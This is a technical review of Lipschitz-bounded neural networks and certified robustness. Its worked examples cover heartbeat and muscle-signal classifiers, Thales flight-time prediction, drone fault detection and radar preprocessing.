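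Spectral normalization also controls only the direction that a matrix stretches most. Signals in other directions can shrink at every layer. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. The Cayley transform produces them from an unconstrained square matrix θ. It forms A = θ − θᵀ and returns

(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), the result has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. Replacing 0.5 with any other number gives another rotation, so gradient descent can change θ freely without breaking the bound.

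In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build the constraint into the optimizer instead. Each update multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by a small rotation. They approximate the rotation with a few terms of a series and reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. This takes so little extra computation that they could train networks with two billion parameters.

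Holding every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 is stricter than necessary, since one layer can amplify a signal if the next one reduces it. Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer uses the Cayley transform to build weights that satisfy the LipSDP inequality for the network as a whole. In a comparison of six layer types in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), the Sandwich layer had the best average rank for accuracy, 2.0, while orthogonal layers had 3.4.

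### A convolution as a system with memory

Heart signals are time series, and convolutional networks are a common way to classify them. With filter weights K₀, K₁ and K₂, a convolution turns a signal w into

yₖ = K₀wₖ + K₁wₖ₋₁ + K₂wₖ₋₂ + b,

where k counts time steps. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, write this as a state-space system, which is the control engineer's description of a device with memory. The state xₖ holds the two previous samples, oldest first:

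```
x(k+1) = A x(k) + B w(k)           A = [ 0  1 ]    B = [ 0 ]
y(k)   = C x(k) + D w(k) + b           [ 0  0 ]        [ 1 ]

C = [ K₂  K₁ ]    D = K₀
```

A discards the oldest sample and moves the other into its place, and B stores the new one. Only C, D and b contain trainable parameters. The size of these matrices does not depend on the signal's length. For 16 filters of length 5 on a single-channel signal, the layer's matrix inequality has 21 rows, whereas LipSDP has to handle about 16,000 neurons for a window of 1,024 samples. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extended this description to images and used it to estimate the Lipschitz constants of trained networks.

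The proof of the bound tracks the difference between two signals as they pass through the network. After layer i, the energy of this difference is the sum of vₖᵀQᵢvₖ over all time steps, where vₖ is the difference at step k and Qᵢ is the layer's matrix. Each layer's inequality ensures that the energy leaving it, measured with Qᵢ, is at most the energy entering it, measured with Qᵢ₋₁. The network's input is measured with Q₀ = L²I and its output with the identity, so chaining the inequalities shows that the squared change in the output is at most L² times the squared change in the input.

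Because a convolution has memory, a difference that enters at one step can still affect the output two steps later. The proof must therefore include the stored energy, xᵀPx, where x is now the difference between the two states. The stored energy after a step must be less than the energy stored before it plus the energy that arrived. The surplus is a quadratic expression in x and the new input difference w, with matrix F. This surplus is the energy available for the layer's output, so F must have only positive eigenvalues.

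Pauli and colleagues find a suitable P with the controllability Gramian, a matrix that describes how far inputs of limited energy can push each part of the state. They set P = X⁻¹, where

X = Σₖ Aᵏ (B Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)ᵏ.

Here ε is a small positive number, and any matrix H gives a valid F. In this example, the sum ends after two terms because the memory is empty after two steps.

With one channel, Qᵢ₋₁ is a number q. If H is diagonal, then P is diagonal with entries p₁ for the older sample and p₂ for the newer one, and F is diagonal with entries p₁, p₂ − p₁ and q − p₂, which add up to q. H therefore divides a fixed energy budget q among the filter weights K₂, K₁ and K₀. For a filter that averages three samples, an equal split proves a gain of at most 1. This bound is exact because the filter passes a constant signal unchanged.

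The last task is to choose filter weights that stay within the budget:

1. An extended Cayley transform turns two unconstrained matrices Y and Z into matrices U and V with UᵀU + VᵀV = I.
2. Let Γ be a diagonal matrix of free nonzero numbers, and let R be a factor of F, so that RᵀR = F.
3. Set the filter weights to [C D] = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀR, and set Qᵢ = 2ΓUᵀUΓ.
4. With T = Γ² as the LipSDP multipliers, the layer's inequality reduces to

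2T − Qᵢ − T[C D]F⁻¹[C D]ᵀT ⪰ 0.

5. Substituting step 3 turns the left side into 2Γ(I − UᵀU − VᵀV)Γ, which is zero.

The inequality therefore holds for all values of the free variables. Qᵢ becomes the input energy matrix of the next layer, and the final layer completes the chain in the same way. Training uses ordinary gradient descent on Y, Z, H, Γ and the biases, without an SDP solver. If a layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values (maximum pooling), Qᵢ must be diagonal, which restricts the choice of weights. Earlier designs applied the Cayley transform to each frequency of the signal, so they had to invert one matrix per sample and worked only for a fixed signal length.

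### Heartbeats

Pauli and colleagues tested the method on 26,490 single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH electrocardiogram database, using half for training and half for testing. The five classes are normal beats, two kinds of conduction block, and premature beats that start in the atria or in the ventricles. They trained networks with L set to 5, 10 and 50, and compared them with ordinary networks and with networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Each row of the table averages five networks.

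| Training | Test accuracy | SDP upper bound on L | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 |
| Weight penalty 0.05 | 92.4% | 45.7 | 13.2 |
| Weight penalty 0.1 | 90.6% | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| L fixed at 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| L fixed at 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 |
| L fixed at 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 |

Fixing L at 50 cut the upper bound to less than a third and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The weight penalty that gave about the same upper bound lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Fixing L at 5 lowered it by 10 points. In every row, the steepest slope found is less than half the upper bound, so either the bounds are loose or the search missed steeper places.

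Pauli and colleagues then searched for the most harmful perturbations of a given Euclidean length. As the perturbations grew, the networks with L fixed at 10 and 50 stayed more accurate than the ordinary and penalized networks. They published these results as curves, without certified radii. *LiST* (2026) explains that accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might do more damage, and that certified accuracy is a lower limit. The heartbeat experiment provides only the upper limit. The smaller values of L do not give a lower limit, because the margins may have shrunk as well.

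Each input to these networks is a single heartbeat that earlier processing has cut out of the recording, so the bound does not cover errors in that step. Pauli and colleagues do not mention keeping each patient's beats in one half of the data. If the same patients appear in both halves, the accuracies may overstate how well the networks work on new patients.

### Muscle signals

For her doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, Neacșu (2023) trained networks to recognize hand gestures from the electrical activity of forearm muscles. Such a classifier could control a rehabilitation device. She obtained a tight bound by allowing only zero or positive weights.

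With non-negative weights, the contributions of different neurons cannot cancel. If the activations have slopes between 0 and 1, the network is steepest when every slope is 1, so the spectral norm of the product of all weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz bound. For networks with mixed signs, Fazlyab and colleagues used this norm only as a reference value for LipSDP. Non-negative weights make an SDP unnecessary, but the restriction is severe because it makes every score monotone in every input and excludes the saturating sensor, which needs a weight of −1. A later chapter of the thesis introduces networks that can represent any ordinary network while keeping almost all weights non-negative.

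After each gradient step, Neacșu's algorithm replaces a layer's weights with the nearest ones that are non-negative and keep the norm of the product of all the layers' weight matrices below the target. This projection needs repeated singular value decompositions, which makes training slow. She also developed approximations that need less computation.

Most of the data came from an armband with eight sensors. The system cuts the signals into 250-millisecond windows that overlap by half and computes eight descriptors per sensor, giving the network 64 inputs. The bound applies to these descriptors, not to the raw muscle signal.

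For seven gestures, networks trained with exact projections reached 75% accuracy at a Lipschitz bound of L = 0.35, 90% at 0.82 and 95% at 0.95. With a looser constraint on the weights, reaching 95% required L = 139,000. For 53 gestures, even the tightest constraints required L = 3.88 to reach 85%. The type of constraint therefore affected the required bound far more than the number of gestures did.

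Neacșu chose a seven-gesture network with L = 0.87 and 92.95% accuracy for the robustness tests. She compared it with two ordinary networks, the best one (99.78%) and one of similar accuracy (92.99%). The tests covered five attack algorithms, artificial noise that imitated poor skin contact from hair or sweat, and a live trial with ten able-bodied volunteers. She reports that the constrained network was more robust to attacks and noise and more reliable in live use.

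The constrained network made 32 times as many errors on undisturbed data as the best ordinary one, although Neacșu concludes that robustness need not reduce accuracy. The overlapping windows produce eight decisions per second. If the test accuracies apply to single windows, the constrained network makes an error about every two seconds, and the ordinary one about once a minute. A user whose electrodes fit well might prefer the ordinary network.

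### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one time step to the next, so it can use older parts of the signal than a network that reads a fixed window. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) adapted LipSDP to recurrent networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. They unroll the network over N steps into a feedforward network whose layers share the same weights, then solve an SDP for that network. They treat the initial hidden state as part of the input, so the bound also covers errors in that state. To cover every output in a sequence, the user solves one SDP for each length up to N and keeps the largest bound.

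The method measures L after training, but training must keep the network stable. If the recurrent weights amplify the state at every step, small disturbances can grow over time, and no single L holds for all sequence lengths. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore penalized recurrent weight matrices with a spectral norm above 1 and stopped training only once the norm was below 1.

The tests used 100 networks that predict water levels in a simulated three-tank system. For a single step, the bound was less than 1% above the steepest slope that a gradient search could find, and for long sequences it was about 30% above. Ten million random samples found much smaller slopes than the gradient search, especially for long sequences, so random sampling can make a network look less sensitive than it is. The bound was highest for short sequences, where errors in the initial state have not yet faded, which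 matters for a sensor that restarts often.

### Does a tight bound cost accuracy?

In both physiological experiments, the tightest bounds came with the lowest accuracy. Béthune and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant can still draw a complicated boundary between classes, so an inability to draw one does not explain the lower accuracy. Dividing all the scores of a classifier with Lipschitz constant L by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions, because the highest score is still the highest.

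They also proved that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce essentially any boundary between two classes, and they trained 1-Lipschitz networks on hard cases. One learned a nearly fractal snowflake curve. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after they replaced the labels with random ones. The random-label test shows that the network can memorize its training data, but it is no evidence that such a network classifies new data well or has useful certified radii.

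The argument also applies only to classification. If a network has to output a physical quantity, dividing the output by L changes the answer, so a small L limits what the network can represent. Some architectures also limit what classifiers can represent. Brau and colleagues explain that plain ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers cannot represent the absolute value without weakening the signal. Sorting activations avoid this problem, and so do connections that add a layer's input to its output.

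Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to the temperature τ, which multiplies the scores in the cross-entropy loss and which most software sets to 1. An ordinary network can compensate by scaling up its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. With a small τ, the loss rewards large average margins more than correct decisions. In a toy example where each class had a large and a small cluster, training with a small τ treated the small clusters as noise. A rare arrhythmia could form such a cluster in heart-monitor data. After adjusting the temperature or the margin setting, they reached 88.2% accuracy with a small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

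This explanation fits the heartbeat results. Dividing the last layer of a network with L = 50 by 50 gives a network with L = 1 and the same decisions, and training the rescaled network at τ = 50 gives the same loss. Pauli and colleagues' three bounds are therefore equivalent to three temperatures for one family of classifiers. The boundaries that reached 94.7% at a bound of 50 were also possible at a bound of 5, but training at that bound favored them less.

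The temperature cannot remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness altogether. Béthune and colleagues found that, for a given architecture on CIFAR-10, settings that raised accuracy beyond a certain point lowered robust accuracy. Massena and colleagues use the temperature to choose a point on this trade-off for networks that label every pixel of an image.

The table shows how much accuracy is left at a given radius in the best results of 2025 and 2026. The figures come from Hu and colleagues' comparison of LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 design based on orthogonal layers. All radii are Euclidean, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The first percentage is accuracy on undisturbed images, and the second is certified accuracy.

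| Images | Radius | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% / 78.3% | 92.7% / 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% / 54.5% | 92.7% / 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6% / 49.1% | 63.6% / 55.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 36/255 | 52.3% / 40.7% | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1 | none reported | 41.0% / 22.4% |

All of these results except LipNeXt's on ImageNet came from training with extra computer-generated images. The radii are small. A perturbation of size 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each colour value by less than one brightness level.

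The two ImageNet rows give the clearest evidence that training for a larger radius lowers accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture once for each radius, and accuracy on undisturbed images fell from 57.0% at the smaller radius to 41.0% at the larger. But some of the loss comes from limited network size and training data. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set also raised both accuracy and certified accuracy.

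The distance between two heartbeats of different classes limits their certified radii, whatever the network, loss or training set. If a normal heartbeat and a premature one are a distance d apart, the output of a classifier that labels both correctly must change somewhere between them, so the two radii cannot add up to more than d. Pauli and colleagues did not report this distance for their heartbeats, so it is unclear how large a radius a heart monitor could have without confusing the two.

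## Thales: separate sensitivity bounds for each input in air traffic and drones

A program that predicts how long a flight will take uses inputs such as distances, delays, coordinates and the name of the airline. Some of these are almost exact, and others are estimates. A single Lipschitz constant, which measures all input errors with one norm, suits a heartbeat classifier because its inputs are all samples of the same voltage, but it is hard to interpret for flight data. Gupta et al. (2022), in *Multivariate Stability of Neural Networks*, therefore computed a separate constant for each input. Their main case is an air traffic application from Thales, a French aerospace and defence company.

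### One number for unlike inputs

Suppose an output equals 10 times the first input plus the second. Its Lipschitz constant is √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05. If the first input is accurate to within 0.01 and the second to within 2, the error vector has a length of at most about 2, so the global bound on the change in output is about 20.1. The true worst case is 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 2 = 2.1. The bound is almost ten times too large because it combines the steep slope of the first input with the large error of the second.

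The constant L also depends on the units. Measuring the first input in metres instead of kilometres changes L, although the predictions stay the same. Engineers usually avoid this by dividing each input by its standard deviation in the training data. But the standard deviation describes how much an input varies between flights, which can be very different from the error in its value for one flight. Route lengths vary by thousands of kilometres, while the error in one route length may be a few dozen kilometres.

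### Partial constants and the Lipschitz star

Gupta et al. replace the Euclidean length of an input change z with a weighted norm,

‖z‖ = √(zᵀΩ⁻¹z),

where Ω is a matrix that the user chooses. If the input errors are Gaussian, a natural choice is their covariance matrix divided by the largest variance. An error in the noisiest input then keeps its ordinary length, and an equally large error in a precise input counts as longer, because it is less likely.

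To study one group of inputs, they make Ω diagonal, with entries of 1 for the group and ε² for the other inputs, where ε is between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.1, the norm multiplies an error outside the group by ten. The Lipschitz constant in this norm is the group's partial Lipschitz constant. It equals the global constant at ε = 1 and, as ε approaches 0, approaches the constant of a network whose other inputs are held fixed.

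Existing software can compute these values. Weighting the norm has the same effect as multiplying the network's first weight matrix by the square root of Ω. At ε = 0, this multiplication sets the columns of all the other inputs to zero. Gupta et al. therefore ran LipSDP on the modified matrix, with one multiplier per neuron.

Adding an input to a group never lowers the group's partial constant. At ε = 0, the global constant is at least the largest single-input constant and at most the square root of the sum of the squared single-input constants. If input i has partial constant θᵢ and is off by at most rᵢ, the output moves by at most θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …, which follows from changing the inputs one at a time. In the example above, this sum is 2.1, the exact worst case.

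Gupta et al. designed the Lipschitz star, a chart of these values with one axis per input, for safety engineers. Each value of ε gives a closed curve, and the curves never cross. The curve for ε = 1 has a radius equal to the global constant on every axis. As ε falls, the curve shrinks most along the axes of the least sensitive inputs, leaving the points of the star on the axes of the most sensitive ones. For 14 inputs, each curve requires solving 14 semidefinite programs. A complete analysis would also have to cover groups of inputs, which is impractical because there are 16,383 possible groups, including 91 pairs.

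### A test with a known answer

Gupta et al. first tested the method on a function whose sensitivities they could calculate:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 100x₃ − x₂² + γx₁x₃,

with every input between −50 and 50. When the interaction term γ is zero, the slopes are 1, −2x₂ and 100. The true single-input constants are therefore 1, 100 and 100, and the global constant is √(1² + 100² + 100²) = 141.4.

They drew 5,000 random samples and used four fifths of them to train networks with two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs. They trained one network normally and the other with spectral normalization, which here held the spectral norm of each of the three weight matrices to the cube root of a target. They adjusted the target until that network's global bound was close to the true constant. Because they scaled the data for training, the comparison assumes they converted the bounds back to the original units.

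| Inputs allowed to vary | True constant | Bound, ordinary training | Bound, spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| x₂ | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| x₃ | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 100.0 | 229.0 | 102.2 |
| x₁, x₃ | 100.0 | 303.1 | 136.0 |
| x₂, x₃ | 141.4 | 314.2 | 141.2 |
| all three | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |

(The paper prints 122.5 as the true constant for x₂ and x₃ together, but its own formula gives 141.4.)

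The normalized mean squared error on the test data was 0.007 with ordinary training and 0.011 with spectral normalization, a modest loss of accuracy. The constrained network's global constant, in the last row, is close to the function's, but checking only that constant would miss the errors in the single-input bounds. The bound for x₁ is almost seven times the true constant, the bound for x₃ is 36% too high, and the bound for x₂ is 24% too low.

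The mismatches for x₁ and x₃ are less conclusive than the others. LipSDP gives upper bounds that hold for all possible inputs, while the true constants apply only between −50 and 50, so the network's real sensitivity to x₁ and x₃ within that range could be lower than the table suggests. A bound restricted to the range would be a fairer comparison, but *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that bound propagation, the usual way to obtain such bounds, becomes uninformative over a large domain.

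The low bound for x₂ proves that the network is wrong somewhere. When x₂ goes from 38.15 to 50, the true output falls by 1,045, but the network's output can fall by at most 76.3 × 11.85 = 904. The network must therefore be off by at least 70 at one of the two points. In general, if the true output changes by D over an input distance d, and D > Ld, a network with Lipschitz constant L has an error of at least (D − Ld)/2 at one of the two points.

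Here the forced error is only about 0.6% of the function's range of 12,600, because the function is steeper than 76.3 only near the edges of the domain. A low average error can easily hide it. A bound of 50 on x₃ would force a much larger error. The function rises by 100 per unit of x₃ everywhere, so over the full range of x₃ it changes by 10,000, while the network's output could change by at most 5,000. The network would therefore be off by at least 2,500 at one end.

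Gupta et al. repeated the test with γ at 0.1 and 1 and found the same pattern. The global bounds were within 2% of the true values, the bounds for x₁ and x₃ were too high, and the bound for x₂ was too low (90.0 and 80.3 instead of 100).

They also propose an index of how strongly two inputs are coupled. The index is the partial constant of the pair divided by the larger of the two single constants, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the true constants for γ = 1, it is 0.14 for x₁ and x₃, which the function multiplies together, and 0.49 for x₂ and x₃, which share no term. The index is high when two inputs have similar maximum slopes that occur in the same place, so it is a poor guide to which inputs interact.

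### Predicting flight times

The Thales network predicts the time between take-off and landing, which air traffic managers use to plan the flow of aircraft. It refines an initial estimate of the flight time, which is one of its 14 inputs. The others are speed, flight distance, departure delay, the latitude, longitude and altitude of both airports, the departure and arrival time slots, the aircraft category and the airline. The network has ten hidden layers of 30 neurons each. Gupta et al. trained it on about 2.2 million samples and tested it on about 740,000.

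This task is regression on tabular data, so the bound limits how far the predicted time can move when the inputs are slightly wrong. There are no classes, no margin and no certified radius. The bound has little meaning for some inputs, such as the airline, because there is no small change from one airline to another. Gupta et al. suggest leaving unordered categories out of the analysis in some cases.

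The star for the ordinarily trained network had its longest points at flight distance and the initial estimate, followed by the longitudes of the two airports. The partial constant of the initial estimate was close to the global constant, which is unsurprising because a refined estimate should depend heavily on the initial one. Gupta et al. suggest that flight distance matters because separation rules prevent aircraft from speeding up to make up for a longer route, and that the longitudes matter because air traffic equipment differs between countries. They did not test either explanation.

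The partial constants also treat inputs as if they could change independently. A longer route normally comes with a longer initial estimate, so changing one while holding the other fixed describes a flight that is rare unless one of the two records is wrong. The general weighted norm can represent this link through off-diagonal entries in a covariance matrix, but the star uses only diagonal matrices.

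Gupta et al. compared spectral normalization with adversarial training on the flight-time network and on predictors trained on three public datasets. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the most harmful small input changes and adds the altered inputs to the training data. The table gives the global bound, followed by the mean absolute error in brackets.

| Predicted quantity | Ordinary training | Spectral normalization | Adversarial training |
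|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.66 (0.0070) | 0.25 (0.0066) | 0.37 (0.0068) |
| Car fuel economy | 2.75 (0.050) | 0.76 (0.040) | 1.84 (0.042) |
| House price; pupil–teacher ratio | 18.56 (2.45; 1.41) | 8.06 (2.96; 1.35) | 16.50 (2.35; 1.32) |
| Flight time | 45.46 (496 s) | 16.62 (479 s) | 34.26 (495 s) |

Spectral normalization cut the flight-time bound by almost two thirds, and the mean error fell by 17 seconds. With one result per method, a gain that small could come from chance differences between training runs. But the constraint clearly did not increase the error, so the ordinary network was probably steeper than the task required. House prices were an exception to the general pattern, with the constraint raising the mean error by 21%, although Gupta et al. conclude that greater stability did not significantly affect performance.

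Gupta et al. scaled every input to unit variance, so the air traffic bound of 16.62 is per standard deviation of input. They must have scaled the output too. If the bound were in seconds, a change of one standard deviation in the inputs would move the prediction by less than 17 seconds, and the network's predictions for short and long flights would be nearly the same. They do not give the output's scaling factor, so an engineer cannot convert the bound into minutes of delay.

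### Elevon faults in small drones

In *Safe Design of Stable Neural Networks for Fault Detection in Small UAVs*, Gupta, Kaakai and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to detect in real time when a drone's elevon is in the wrong position. Elevons are the hinged surfaces at the back edge of a tailless aircraft's wing that control both pitch and roll. The researchers measured the detector's stability with the Lipschitz constant and improved it with spectral normalization. They report that the detector became more stable while its accuracy stayed high.

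Small drones need fault-detection software because they have little room for spare hardware. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Drones using Machine Learning* explains that crewed aircraft usually rely on duplicate equipment, whereas a small drone has to infer a fault from the signals it already measures. The study used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which doesn't need an accurate model of the aircraft.

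Data from flights with faults are scarce. Bronz, Baskaya and colleagues (2020) recorded and published eleven flight logs in *Real-time Fault Detection on Small Fixed-Wing UAVs using Machine Learning*. In real flights, their support vector machine detected control surfaces that had lost some effectiveness with up to 95% accuracy. They warn that the limited data could lead to overfitting, and they found that small asymmetries in the airframe affected the predictions. A detector that has learned the peculiarities of one airframe may fail on another, and a low Lipschitz constant would not reveal this.

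A fault detector also has to react to small differences, which limits how stable it can be. As with heartbeats of different classes, the distance s between a healthy and a faulty reading caps the sum of their certified radii. For some faults, s is zero at first. An elevon stuck in its neutral position produces the same readings as a working one until the autopilot tries to move it, so until then no detector can classify both correctly, whatever its certified radius. A partial loss of effect causes a milder form of this problem, because s is smaller for less severe faults. The specification therefore has to state the mildest fault the detector must find and how soon after a command it must find it.

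### A Lipschitz target as an engineering requirement

Gupta et al. propose that engineers set targets for both the Lipschitz constant and accuracy before training. The Lipschitz target would come from a safety analysis of the acceptable perturbations of each output, given the range of the inputs. They describe this as current practice in many industries, but do not link their own figure of 16.62 to any tolerance on flight times.

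In the simplest derivation, if input errors have length at most r and may move the output by at most E, the Lipschitz bound L must not exceed E/r. But if this bound is lower than the real system's own sensitivity, a network that meets it must make errors.

Aircraft that fly at 800 km/h take 4.5 seconds to cover each kilometre. If a flight-time predictor uses only route length, route lengths can be wrong by 50 km, and the safety analysis allows this error to move the prediction by at most 120 seconds, then the target sensitivity bound is 2.4 seconds per kilometre. Between two routes that differ by 1,000 km, the real flight time changes by 4,500 seconds but the prediction changes by at most 2,400, so the predictor is off by at least 1,050 seconds on one of them. The requirement was meant to keep errors below two minutes, but it causes an error of more than 17 minutes. The only real remedies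 are to know the route length more accurately or to accept a larger tolerance.

A usable target must therefore lie between the sensitivity of the real system and E/r. Gupta et al. could calculate the lower limit for the synthetic function. There is no known formula for flight times, and the steepest real slope is hard to estimate from data because noise in the records can look like a steep slope.

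The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant also depends on how the system is used. *Computationally Light Spectrally Normalized Memory Neuron Network based Estimator for GPS-Denied operation* (2022) describes a network that predicts a small drone's position one time step ahead from its current position, orientation and rotor speeds. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the typical error was about 6 cm, compared with 50 cm without spectral normalization. The paper recommends a higher constant for drones that often make sharp manoeuvres, since a constant that suits calm flight could make the estimator respond too slowly in an emergency.

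Target Lipschitz constants are better justified in control, where a proof about the whole system may need a bound on the network. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (2024) derives, before training, the largest permissible Lipschitz constant of a controller from a safety analysis of the drone and controller together. An earlier version of the method estimated the network's constant in the maximum norm, which was too pessimistic to be practical for networks with many neurons. The 2024 version uses the Euclidean norm and LipSDP, so more networks can be shown to meet the limit.

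In *Neural-ESO* (2026), a network predicts the disturbances acting on a machine. The proof that the control loop is stable requires a limit on how fast this prediction can change, which spectral normalization provides. The proof does not require the predictions to be accurate, and because the network is trained on another algorithm's estimates, it can learn their errors.

A predictor or detector that meets the target still needs most of its safety case. It can meet a single global target and still have the wrong distribution of sensitivities across its inputs, as in the synthetic test. Separate targets for each input would be better. A designer can enforce them because the partial constant of an input is at most the length of its column in the first weight matrix times the spectral norms of the later layers. But a network could meet these targets too and still respond in the wrong direction,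 for example by predicting shorter times for longer routes. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a separate requirement for networks that replace a physical model. It also expresses stability as a permitted output band around each point, so the tolerance can vary across the input range.

A Lipschitz bound can contribute to a proof of accuracy if test data supply the correct answers. In a talk on this problem, Paul Novello sought to bound the largest error a Lipschitz network can make anywhere in its domain. Suppose the real function has constant K, the network has constant L, and a point lies at distance r from a test point where the network's error is e. Moving from the test point changes the true value by at most Kr and the prediction by at most Lr, so the error at the new point is at most

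e + (K + L)r.

This bound concerns correctness, but it requires closely spaced test data and a value for K, which is usually unknown. For the constrained network in the synthetic test, K + L is 282.6. If the 1,000 test points formed a regular grid, inputs could be up to 8.7 units from the nearest test point, and the bound at that distance would be e plus about 2,450, which is a fifth of the function's range. With 14 inputs the gaps are much wider, since a regular grid of 740,000 points has fewer than three points along each axis. Real flights occupy only a small part of that space, so the distances are shorter, but the bound is then useful only for flights that resemble those in the test data.

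## Radar classifiers: from antenna noise to certified radius

The Thales flight-time predictor takes 14 numbers as input, and some of them are almost exact. A radar classifier may take tens of thousands, and the receiver's electronics add noise to all of them. To use a Lipschitz bound, an engineer has to trace that noise from the antenna through several processing steps to the network's input, then compare its size there with the certified radius.

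### What the network receives

A radar transmits radio waves and records the echoes as complex numbers. The magnitude of each number is the strength of the echo, and its angle, called the phase, is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo returned. A network can take the real and imaginary parts as two real inputs without changing the Euclidean norm.

Few networks take these samples directly as input. Car radars usually transmit a wave whose frequency sweeps upwards, so a Fourier transform of the mixed signal separates objects by distance. A second Fourier transform across successive sweeps separates them by speed, because motion shifts the frequency of an echo (the Doppler effect). The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid with one cell for each combination of distance and speed.

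A walking person's arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso. A micro-Doppler spectrogram, computed from Fourier transforms of short, overlapping windows of the radar signal, shows these speeds over time. Synthetic-aperture radar combines echoes from many positions along the path of a moving aircraft or vehicle to form an image as detailed as one from a very large antenna.

### Carrying the bound through the preprocessing

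If the preprocessing has Lipschitz constant P, the certified radius at the antenna is at least the network's radius divided by P. The table lists the Lipschitz constants of common preprocessing steps in the Euclidean norm.

| Step | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Unitary Fourier transform | 1 |
| Subtracting each range cell's average over time | 1 |
| Fourier transforms of 64-sample windows, one every 16 samples | 1.11 |
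| Magnitude | 1 |
| Squared magnitude, for amplitudes up to B | 2B |
| Decibels, with a floor at amplitude a₀ | 8.69/a₀ |

A unitary Fourier transform preserves the length of every vector. Most software omits the scaling that makes the transform unitary, so the Lipschitz constant for N samples becomes √N, or 32 for a window of 1,024. Subtracting the average removes echoes from walls and other stationary objects. Gao (2026) notes in *Generalization Theory for Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition* that this step is a projection, so it can reduce the distance between two signals but never increase it.

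The value 1.11 is for Blackman windows, which taper at both ends. Each sample appears in four windows, but the squares of its weights add up to at most 1.23, whose square root is 1.11.

Converting an amplitude a to decibels gives 20 log₁₀ a, whose slope, 8.69/a, grows without bound as a approaches zero. Replacing every amplitude below a floor a₀ with a₀ makes the Lipschitz constant finite. If the floor is 0.05 and the designer divides the decibel values by 50 to scale them for the network, the combined constant is 8.69/(0.05 × 50) = 3.5, and a certified radius of 0.99 at the network's input shrinks to 0.28 at the antenna.

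A higher floor gives a smaller Lipschitz constant but erases weak echoes. *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving*, a review by Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues (2024), gives a pedestrian's radar cross-section as 0.01 square metres, at most a thousandth of a truck's. At the same distance, the pedestrian's echo therefore has at most about 1/32 of the truck's amplitude. A floor low enough to keep the pedestrian's echo gives a constant at least about 32 times the slope at the truck's amplitude.

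Many car radars also compare each signal peak with a detection threshold and output only the peaks above it, as a list of points. This thresholding step has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a bound for a network that reads the list does not extend back to the antenna signal.

### Noise longer than the certified radius

Suppose a network with L = 1 takes 1,000 samples as input, and the receiver adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each. The noise vector has a typical length of √1000 × 0.05 = 1.58, which varies by only about 0.04 between readings. For scores of 2.1 and 0.7, the certified radius is 0.99, so ordinary receiver noise moves almost every reading beyond it.

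Random noise can exceed the certified radius without causing an error, because it rarely points in the worst direction. If the gap between the two scores depends on only one direction in the input space, only the noise along that direction matters, and its standard deviation is 0.05 however many samples there are. The gap then has a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.05 = 0.07, so the margin of 1.4 is 20 standard deviations.

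This argument fails for a network that responds to the total energy of a disturbance δ. If the winning score falls by ‖δ‖/√2 and the rival score rises by the same amount, the network also has L = 1, but its gap is 1.4 − √2‖δ‖. At a noise length of 1.58 the gap is −0.84, so noise would change the network's answer nearly every time. Radar networks that work with magnitudes can behave somewhat like this, because magnitudes are never negative, so noise raises the average over empty cells.

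The Lipschitz bound becomes useful again if the engineer measures the average gap under noise between the winning class's score and a rival's. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a function with Lipschitz constant K falls more than t below its average with probability at most exp(−t²/(2K²σ²)). The gap has K = √2. If its average is 0.5 and σ = 0.05, the probability that the rival overtakes the winner is at most e⁻²⁵, or about 1 in 70 billion. The result does not cover interference, which is neither independent nor Gaussian.

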